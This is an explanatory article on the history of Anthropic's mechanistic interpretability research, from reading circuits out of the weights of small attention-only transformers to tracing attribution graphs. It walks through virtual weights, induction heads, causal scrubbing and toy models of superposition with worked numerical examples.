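# Reading circuits from weights and tracing them on inputs: how Anthropic's interpretability work moved to attribution graphs, 2021 to 2026

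## Two ways to find a circuit in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. A language model learns these steps when developers train it on a large amount of text, which sets the values of billions of numbers inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its interpretability team has published on this problem since 2021.

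Much of Anthropic's interpretability work is a search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) looked for circuits in the weights of very small models, where a finding holds for any text the model receives. By March 2025 the same team had turned to tracing individual prompts through a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, mainly to avoid the problem of weights that appear to connect two concepts but have no useful function.

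### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token after each one. The 2021 models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be divided differently depending on whether a space precedes it. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front might be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph".

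The model first replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Each position in the text then has its own vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

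Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions in the text and MLP layers as processing it within a position. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how strongly to draw on, or "attend" to, each position up to the current one, then copies some of the information found there into the current position's stream.

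An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are entries in the stream. Because of the nonlinear function, doubling the input need not double the output, so the two matrices can't be multiplied together into a single fixed table of connections that describes the whole layer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's trained numbers, so a method that can't deal with them leaves most of the model unexplained.

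After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. When researchers explain why a model answered "basketball", they usually explain why the logit for "basketball" was high.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Weights are fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every input. An activation is the value a unit takes on a particular input, and it changes from one token to the next. In a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader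 who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of 0.8 between two units is uninformative until we know what the units respond to.

Finding a circuit therefore starts with units whose meaning is known, which the field calls features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In the simplest case, the combination is a single neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explained such mixtures by superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons.

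"Feature" has been hard to define more precisely. Defining it as a property that people can articulate excludes anything a network detects for which people have no concept. Defining it as any function of the input makes a "car and cat detector" count as much as a car detector, which seems wrong to Olah. He leans towards calling features the independent units into which a network's activations decompose, though he admits that this is fuzzier. Most of the research uses the word for a direction, or a unit in an auxiliary network trained to extract features, that responds to something a person can describe. The 2021 framework could not identify even these features, as Olah recalls in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), because the team then had no way to extract them from superposition.

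*Zoom In* originally defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the network itself. The earlier feature excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. For example, a simple curve detector connects to a more refined one later in the network through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, and the strong positive weights trace the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues could read the detection algorithm from these weights. They then set all the weights of a fresh copy of the curve detectors by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the copy behaved much like the original.

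The word "circuit" has since taken on a broader meaning. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that many papers now use it for any subgraph of a network's components, with connection strengths found by measuring the network or intervening on it as it runs. Two diagrams with labelled nodes and numbered arrows may therefore look alike even though the numbers are weights in one and, in the other, measures of how much one component affected another on particular inputs.

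### One connection in numbers

The grid of weights between two curve detectors is easy to locate because the detectors are close together in the network. Two features in a transformer may be twenty layers apart, with no stored weight linking them. They can still interact, because one adds a vector to the residual stream and the other later reads from it. Since the stream is a running sum, one can calculate the strength of the link by multiplying what the first feature writes by what the second reads. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual weight. They defined it for whole layers, as the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, and the same calculation works for a pair of features.

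Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. Whenever feature S is active it writes the vector (1, 0), scaled by its activation. Feature T, in a later layer, reads along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which means that it multiplies the first entry of the stream by 0.8, the second by 0.6, and adds the two. The virtual weight from S to T is

1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

On a prompt where S has activation 5, it writes (5, 0) and contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 to the input of T. On a prompt where S is inactive, it contributes nothing, although the virtual weight is still 0.8.

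Another feature, R, writes (0, 1). Its virtual weight to T is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for S. On a prompt where S has activation 5 and R has activation 10, the stream holds (5, 10), and T receives 4.0 from S and 6.0 from R, or 10.0 in all. R therefore has a larger effect on T than S does on this prompt, even though its virtual weight is lower.

The general rule is that the contribution of a source s to a target t equals the activation of s times the weight from s to t. Ameisen and colleagues use this product as the strength of each arrow in their attribution graphs, the one-prompt diagrams they introduced in March 2025:

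A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t).

A weight-based analysis is about the 0.8. Its conclusion, which is meant to hold for every input, is that each unit of activation in S adds 0.8 to what T receives through the stream. An activation-based analysis is about the 4.0, the amount S supplied to T's input on this particular prompt. This second kind of analysis also depends on weights, because each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight.

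Each method leaves something out. A researcher can't tell from the figure 0.8 whether S and T are ever active on the same text. If they never are, the connection plays no part in the model's behaviour on real text. Ameisen and colleagues found that such pairs can have large virtual weights in practice, because millions of features share one stream. A graph of the features active on a single prompt omits these pairs automatically, but it also omits everything S does on other prompts, including its effect on features that were inactive on this one.

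The arithmetic is also more complicated in real models. T activates only if its total input passes a threshold, and S may affect T indirectly, through other features. The example also assumes that S and T are at the same position in the text. If S is active on an earlier word, an attention head has to carry its output to T's position, and the size of the contribution depends on how strongly the head attends to that word. That strength changes with the prompt, so even a direct connection between two features can have a part that no fixed number describes.

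### What researchers want from each

The attraction of studying a model's weights is that an account of them might extend to inputs nobody has tried, whereas testing can only sample the possible inputs. Elhage and colleagues begin by observing that developers and users keep discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training.

Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by going through its responses one by one, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Researchers can instead study toy networks with very few input dimensions, or study how a network behaves near a single example. People who reverse engineer ordinary software read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all its inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of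 them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people do eventually understand them.

Olah acknowledges the weak point in the analogy. Programs mostly keep separate things in separate places in memory, and he writes that trying to understand one that did not "seems terrifying". Superposition puts neural networks in a similar position. Researchers can avoid this problem in attention-only transformers by describing all of the model's operations in terms of input tokens and output predictions, since people already know what tokens mean. They cannot do this for models with MLP layers.

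Researchers still hope to understand networks from their weights, despite the difficulty. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic's team, opens with the goal of reading a network the way one reads a computer program. Outside Anthropic, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the field's purpose as finding out how networks use their parameters.

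A trace starts instead with a behaviour that somebody has already seen. For example, a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and a researcher wants to know which intermediate steps led to that answer. Tracing has the great practical advantage of leaving far fewer pairs of features to examine. The largest set of features that Ameisen and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.5 Haiku contains 30 million, or some 450 trillion possible pairs. On an average token only 235 of those features are active, or about 27,000 pairs. That is still too many to read comfortably, and a prompt has many tokens, but software can rank the contributions and discard the small ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) could use this approach to study a model that Anthropic was selling to customers, whereas the 2021 work had gone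 no further than models with two layers and no MLPs.

Attribution graphs sacrifice generality. Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as a set of interpretable units joined by connections that are valid everywhere, and say their own method "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph". Four months later, Olah, Turner and Conerly wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding the spurious connections had been their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs. They added that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability still requires global analysis, and that these connections may be the main obstacle to it.

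## 2021: reading small attention-only transformers from their weights

The framework that Elhage and colleagues published in December 2021 grew out of the Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles on image classifiers from 2020 and 2021. Olah and colleagues opened the series by reading the curve detectors in InceptionV1, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) showed that a hand-built copy imitated those detectors across a range of curve radii and orientations. For neurons in non-adjacent layers, the researchers multiplied the weight matrices between them and ignored any nonlinear functions. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) warn in *Visualizing Weights* that this can mislead. Some neurons detect an object's boundary by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. A fine-texture neuron two layers earlier excites or inhibits such a neuron depending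 on the context, so the multiplied weights cancel out and the two neurons look unconnected.

An attention-only transformer has far fewer nonlinear functions to ignore. Elhage and colleagues studied such models with zero, one and two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. Most of their models had 12 heads per layer. They left out MLP layers partly because attention heads posed problems that had not come up in the vision work, and partly because they had made much less progress on MLP neurons. They also set aside layer normalization, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream. Nearly all of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor changes with the input.

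### An attention head as two matrices

A head has four weight matrices. At each position, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn the residual stream into a query and a key, two short vectors that usually have 64 entries each in these models. The head scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of the later position's query and the earlier position's key. The softmax function then converts all the scores for one position into positive fractions that add up to 1, and these fractions are the attention pattern. The value matrix W_V produces a third short vector, the value, at each position. The head averages the values in proportion to the attention pattern, and the output matrix W_O converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream.

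Queries matter only through their products with keys, and values only through what the output matrix does to them. One can therefore multiply the four matrices together in pairs:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V.

W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. Running a model with these matrices would be very slow, but it is mathematically equivalent and replaces two sets of intermediate vectors that have no obvious meaning with two direct maps on the residual stream.

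### Path expansion

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers. It multiplies each token by the embedding matrix W_E to get the residual stream, then multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits. The whole model is the product W_U W_E, a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Since the model's prediction depends only on the current token, the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" should get a high score after "Barack".

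To include an attention layer, write t(i) for the token at position i, and A^h(i, j) for the fraction of attention that head h pays from position i to position j. After one layer, the logits at position i are

W_U W_E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i, j) · W_U W^h_OV W_E t(j).

The model is a product of three steps (embed, attend, unembed), and the middle step is a sum because each head adds its output to the residual stream. Multiplying out gives a sum of products, just as a(1 + b)c = ac + abc. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term describes one route from an input token to the logits. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 such routes, one through each head and one that bypasses them all.

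The direct route is again the bigram table. In a model with layers, it doesn't match the bigram statistics exactly, because other routes predict part of them. It tends to hold pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### Skip-trigrams in the one-layer model

Each remaining route contains two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can read their entries directly. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between every pair of tokens.

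Large entries in the QK and OV tables for the same source token together describe a pattern of the form "A … B C", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head attends to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". They found many such patterns by searching the tables for large entries. In one, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other entries encoded LaTeX commands and HTML escape sequences.

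Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and their QK circuits attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads partly specialize in names that the tokenizer sometimes splits, such as "Ralph". When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". This copying is a crude form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to earlier parts of the same text.

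The tables also exposed a systematic error. A head stores a three-way pattern as two pairwise ones, roughly

f(source, current, next) = f₁(source, current) × f₂(source, next).

Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind but did not measure how much the errors reduced the model's accuracy. The example supports the case for reading weights, because few people would think to test a model on "keep at mind", but the factored form shows that a head with the first two patterns must also have the other two.

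### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

A single expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary statistic that would at least identify the copying heads.

The researchers used eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to this group raises the logits of the same group, in the same proportions. For example, if plural nouns have positive weights in the group and singular nouns have negative weights, each kind promotes itself and suppresses the other. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of their eigenvalues are complex numbers. In the one-layer model,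 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significant copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, attending to the first might change the two logits by −1 and −3, and attending to the second might change them by +2 and +4. The matrix of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues as a sign of "copying on average". They also considered other measures, such as how often attending to a token raises its own logit more than any other, but none seemed to capture the idea fully. In slightly larger models they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and it is unclear whether a definition of copying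 should include those.

### How well the tables explain a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues wrote that they understood one-layer attention-only models in the sense that one understands a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. They thought the algorithm was no longer a mystery, but the tables held far too much for a person to keep in mind. They also noted that an entry may be close to zero only because another head already does the same job, and that attention scores cannot be compared across different current tokens, because softmax only compares scores for the same current token.

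Softmax also creates a more serious problem, because the fractions must add up to 1, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. Suppose a head gives the opening token of a text a score of 0 and an earlier token S a score of 3. If these are the only candidates, S receives 95% of the attention. If a third token, X, has a score of 6 and no effect on any logit, the share that S receives falls to 5%. The skip-trigram that starts from S then almost disappears, and a reader who looked up S in the tables would not notice. A head could use this to switch off a whole set of patterns. It might attend strongly to programming keywords and copy nothing from them, so that patterns suited to news articles have no effect inside code.

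As a result, one-layer models can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. For example, the current token might always be the same, while the correct next token depends on whether two earlier tokens match. Neither earlier token is informative alone, so adding up their separate contributions can't give the answer. Two heads can solve the problem if, in each head, one value of the first token takes all the attention and leaves none for the second. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* studies such cases, where what a head copies from one token depends on tokens it isn't attending to. A commenter on that post objects to treating one-layer attention models as sets of skip-trigrams.

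Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that the attention pattern is technically a function of all the possible source tokens, because softmax normalizes across them. One can also keep the skip-trigram description and add that skip-trigrams compete, with the QK table giving the strength of each competitor. That seems right but incomplete. The weights contain the whole mechanism, including every score, but to know what a particular entry does in practice, one must also know from the data which other tokens tend to appear in the same text. The claim that skip-trigrams can be read off without regard to context was therefore too strong.

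### Composition between two layers

A second attention layer can read what the first one wrote. Without this, a two-layer model would merely have more heads for storing skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head, according to which of its inputs the output reaches:

- Q-composition: the output affects the later head's query, and so what that head looks for from the current position.
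- K-composition: the output affects the later head's keys, and so which earlier positions match the query.
- V-composition: the output affects the later head's values, and so what information that head moves.

V-composition is the easiest to describe, because the two heads act as a single "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another attends to the previous clause, together they can move information from the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition, which don't reduce to a simpler head, change the later head's attention pattern so that it can depend on context as well as the identity of each token.

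Path expansion covers all three. With 12 heads in each layer, the logits become a sum over 169 routes: one direct route, 24 through a single head and 144 through a virtual head. The second layer's attention scores expand the same way. Each score multiplies the stream at one position by W_QK and by the stream at another position. The stream at both positions now includes the first layer's output, so the expansion has terms in which first-layer heads contribute to the query side, the key side, both or neither.

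To find out which heads actually compose, the researchers calculated a score for every pair. For K-composition between a first-layer head h₁ and a second-layer head h₂ it is

‖W^h₂_QK W^h₁_OV‖ / (‖W^h₂_QK‖ · ‖W^h₁_OV‖).

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a matrix. If h₁ writes only to directions of the stream that the keys of h₂ don't read from, the product in the numerator is zero, and so is the score. The score is high when the keys of h₂ read from the same directions h₁ writes to. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK in the numerator, and V-composition uses the OV matrix of h₂. Random matrices also produce a small score, so the researchers subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape.

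"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported only one significant kind of composition in the two-layer model it analysed. A single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, fed the keys of several second-layer heads. The paper named these second-layer heads induction heads.

### How an induction head works

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The name splits into the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has to predict the final "ley". The two layers do this together:

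1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about "urs" into the stream. The stream at that position now records both the token "ley" and the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. The induction head computes its key for that position from the copied information, so the key represents "urs".
3. At the second "urs", the induction head computes its query from the current token. The query matches the key at the first "ley", and the head attends there.
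4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

A one-layer model can't do this in general, because each key depends only on the token at its own position and carries no record of the token before it. *Attention with Markov* reports the same limit in transformers trained on first-order Markov chains, sequences in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token. Models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism, which single-layer models were unable to do.

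If this account is right, the OV circuit of an induction head should copy, and the part of its QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should match tokens with themselves. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of each matrix were, and the induction heads all fell in the extreme corner where both were positive. They noted that this result was not circular, even though they had picked out those heads for their high K-composition. A high composition score shows only that two matrices interact strongly. It gives no reason to expect that the interaction matches identical tokens, or that the OV circuits copy.

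### The correction to the composition diagram

The diagram of composition scores turned out to be wrong. Working directly with 50,000-by-50,000 matrices would be very slow, so the researchers had written a library that uses the much smaller matrices whose products form them. AB and BA have the same eigenvalues, apart from extra zeros, so the library could calculate the eigenvalues of a 64-by-64 matrix instead. It mistakenly applied a similar reordering to the Frobenius norm, which reordering can change. For example, if A is zero except for a 1 in its top right corner, and B is zero except for a 1 in its top left corner, then AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1.

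As a result, the published scores measured something more specific than composition. For a previous-token head and an induction head, they measured how much the induction head's query came from the same part of the residual stream that the previous-token head moved information into. Induction requires that overlap, so the faulty scores were high for induction and low for other kinds of composition.

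In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah wrote in a note on the error that the model contains more composition than the original diagram suggested. The error did not affect the explanation of how induction heads work or any other diagram. But the model no longer fits the simple picture in which one first-layer head feeds a few induction heads and the other heads act more or less as skip-trigrams.

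### Where the analysis relied on activations

Although the framework is about weights, the researchers also ran their models on text at several points. They first saw what the induction heads do by looking at attention patterns on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where "Dursley" and "Potters" recur. They scaled each pattern by the size of the value vectors, because an idle head often attends to a token from which it moves very little information.

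One paragraph of a famous book is weak evidence about a head's general behaviour, so the researchers tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such text, but the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. This is good evidence that the heads can perform induction in general, though they may also do other things on ordinary text.

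Another technique separates the two circuits by running the model twice, first to record all the attention patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, apart from the scaling in layer normalization, because the softmax step no longer varies with the input. Attribution graphs later relied on the same technique and had the same limitation, since the frozen patterns are correct only for the text that produced them.

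Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns to check whether virtual attention heads matter. Each virtual head looked unimportant in their scores, but the small effects of all 144 might add up. They couldn't switch off a virtual head directly, because it exists only in the expanded equations, so they ran the model repeatedly with its original attention patterns. In the first of these runs, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the next, they added the saved outputs in place of the new ones, which allowed paths through at most one head. A further run allowed paths through up to two. The drop in the model's prediction error, or loss, from one run to the next measures how much the longer paths contribute.

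The virtual heads contributed little in this model, and the paths through single second-layer heads mattered most. Freezing the attention patterns preserves whatever Q- and K-composition did to them, so the experiment is not evidence against either kind of composition. The researchers relied on data to decide which terms of a weight-based equation to focus on.

They also pointed out how activation-based methods can go wrong. Someone who looked only at an induction head's attention pattern would see it attend to "ley" but miss the previous-token head that made this possible. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how the output would respond to a tiny change in an input, may miss it too. If the head already places nearly all its attention on "ley", a tiny change to the key makes almost no difference, so the preceding "urs" appears not to matter.

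### Testing the induction account

The random-token experiment and the eigenvalues are consistent with the four-step account, but neither measures how much of the heads' useful work the account explains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for measuring this. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations don't matter for a given behaviour. The method replaces those activations with the values they take on unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should predict just as well as before.

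*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer, on tokens where induction tends to help. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the inputs that were important under a given hypothesis, and measured how much of the 0.053 difference this recovered.

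The standard account makes three claims about the inputs of an induction head: the query comes from the current token's embedding, the key comes from the previous-token head, and the value comes from the embedding of the attended token. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference, but together they recovered only 35%. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis step by step.

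| What the induction heads may use from the first layer | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous-token head, and only for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All heads, at the current or previous token, with attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, but the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with three heads treated as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
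| The same, with special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The last two changes came from examining the first-layer heads. Three of them often attended to every copy of the current token in the text, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token alone. The previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token; in "I've", for example, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". Leaving all of these heads unmodified for queries and keys recovered 91%, but that hypothesis is less specific about the mechanism.

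On this evidence, the four-step account poorly describes what the induction heads in that model do, even on tokens chosen to suit it. Most of the missing performance came from additional sources of the same kind of information, such as a match on two or three tokens instead of one. The name "induction head" still fits reasonably well, but a circuit diagram with one arrow from one previous-token head does not.

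Elhage and colleagues called K-composition with a previous-token head the minimal way to build an induction head, and did not claim that this simple circuit was a full explanation in every model. They noted that other two-layer models have a head that attends further back, presumably so that longer sequences can be matched. Their corrected diagram similarly shows two induction heads drawing on the last several tokens. When the scrubbing researchers described their experiment to some of the Anthropic researchers who wrote the follow-up paper on induction heads, the Anthropic researchers guessed roughly the right recovery figure. People close to the work evidently knew that the simple circuit was incomplete, although readers could easily have taken it for a full explanation.

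### Beyond two layers

Elhage and colleagues described their paper as a foothold. They reported that large models also form many induction heads through K-composition with previous-token heads, and they expected the framework to explain parts of such models. But path expansion becomes unmanageable as layers are added. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 169 routes to the logits and a ten-layer model has about 138 billion, even before the attention scores are expanded. *Universal Response* (2024) still cited two-layer attention-only toy models as the setting in which researchers had reverse-engineered induction.

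The missing MLP layers were a more basic limitation. They hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues expected to understand less than the remaining third without studying them, because many attention heads read from MLP layers or write to them. Path expansion can still show which tokens excite a neuron in the first MLP layer and how a neuron in the last one affects the logits. Understanding the layers in between requires knowing what individual neurons mean. The team had found few neurons they could interpret, and suspected superposition was the reason.

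## 2022 to 2024: superposition and the discovery of interference weights

Path expansion can't fully describe a transformer with even one MLP layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called a one-layer transformer with an ordinary MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If this neuron has a weight of 0.8 to the logit of some token, the weight might reflect something the model learned about Korean or about citations, or it might be a side effect that does little harm in any of the four contexts. A weight between two polysemantic neurons is even harder to interpret, because if each neuron responds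 to four unrelated things, the weight can combine up to sixteen relationships.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads", the team's March 2022 follow-up, relied more on ablation (switching off a component and measuring what changes) and correlation for larger models. These methods can show that a head matters without showing what its weights mean.

### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition was the team's main explanation for polysemantic neurons, but in 2021 nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough that they could look for it directly. They made up the features themselves, so they knew in advance what the features were.

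Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction, b contains one bias per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

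Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, because the interference from storing another feature always outweighs the benefit. The ReLU changes this by setting negative interference to zero, so that it adds no error when only one feature is active. A small negative bias can remove weak positive interference too. When features were rarely active, the trained networks stored more of them than they had dimensions.

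With five equally important features, two dimensions and each feature active 5% of the time, the network arranges the features as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, each entry of WᵀW is the cosine of the angle between two features. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31 and the cosine of 144 degrees is about −0.81, which gives:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
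|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| To 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| To 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| To 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| To 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five outputs before the ReLU are the first column of the table. The ReLU sets both entries of −0.81 to zero. A bias of −0.31 would also bring the two neighbours' entries to zero, but it would lower feature 1's output to 0.69. Trained networks use a slight negative bias and adjust the lengths of the directions to compensate, so the actual pentagon lies a little off the unit circle.

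If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their directions add up to a vector that points along feature 2, with length 0.62. An input in which feature 2 alone has value 0.62 produces the same vector, so the network gives the same output for both. Ignoring the bias, it outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two features that are present. Such failures are tolerable because they are rare. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five are active together on only about 2%.

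In larger toy models, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features often formed separate small shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Features in different shapes did not interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to their setup, but they were more confident that superposition itself would also occur in real models.

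### The same matrix read as a circuit

The table above shows how much the five stored features overlap, and its entries are also virtual weights. The entry in row 2, column 1 is the connection from input feature 1 to output feature 2. The network's task is to copy each feature to itself, so the intended circuit is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else), and all 20 off-diagonal entries are unwanted.

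The network can't fix this by adjusting the unwanted entries one at a time, because any matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2 and the five-by-five identity has rank 5. Turning feature 2 away from feature 1 brings it closer to feature 3. Someone who examined this network without knowing its purpose would see a connection of −0.81 between features 1 and 3 and might well invent a reason why one suppresses the other.

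The unwanted entries affect the output, so an attacker can raise the output for one feature by making small changes to many other inputs that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks limited to 10% of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) in practice, since other theories also explain them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the hypothesis in three experiments on toy models and the image classifier ResNet18, and found that superposition can control robustness in the toy models.

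Another result in *Toy Models* is relevant to the choice between reading weights and tracing prompts. The researchers created two groups of features, with features in the same group tending to appear together, and found that the network made the features within each group nearly perpendicular. On a narrow set of inputs that activates only one group, the network behaves almost as if it had no superposition. Elhage and colleagues noted that this could help researchers understand a model locally, but they thought safety claims would need explanations that hold for all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

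### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If overlapping features cause the problem, one remedy is to train a model without them. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing activations to be sparse, to the point where only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

The team explained the failure with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, never occur together, are equally common, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training for next-token prediction therefore tends to produce polysemantic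 neurons even without superposition, and the team concluded that changing the architecture would not solve the problem.

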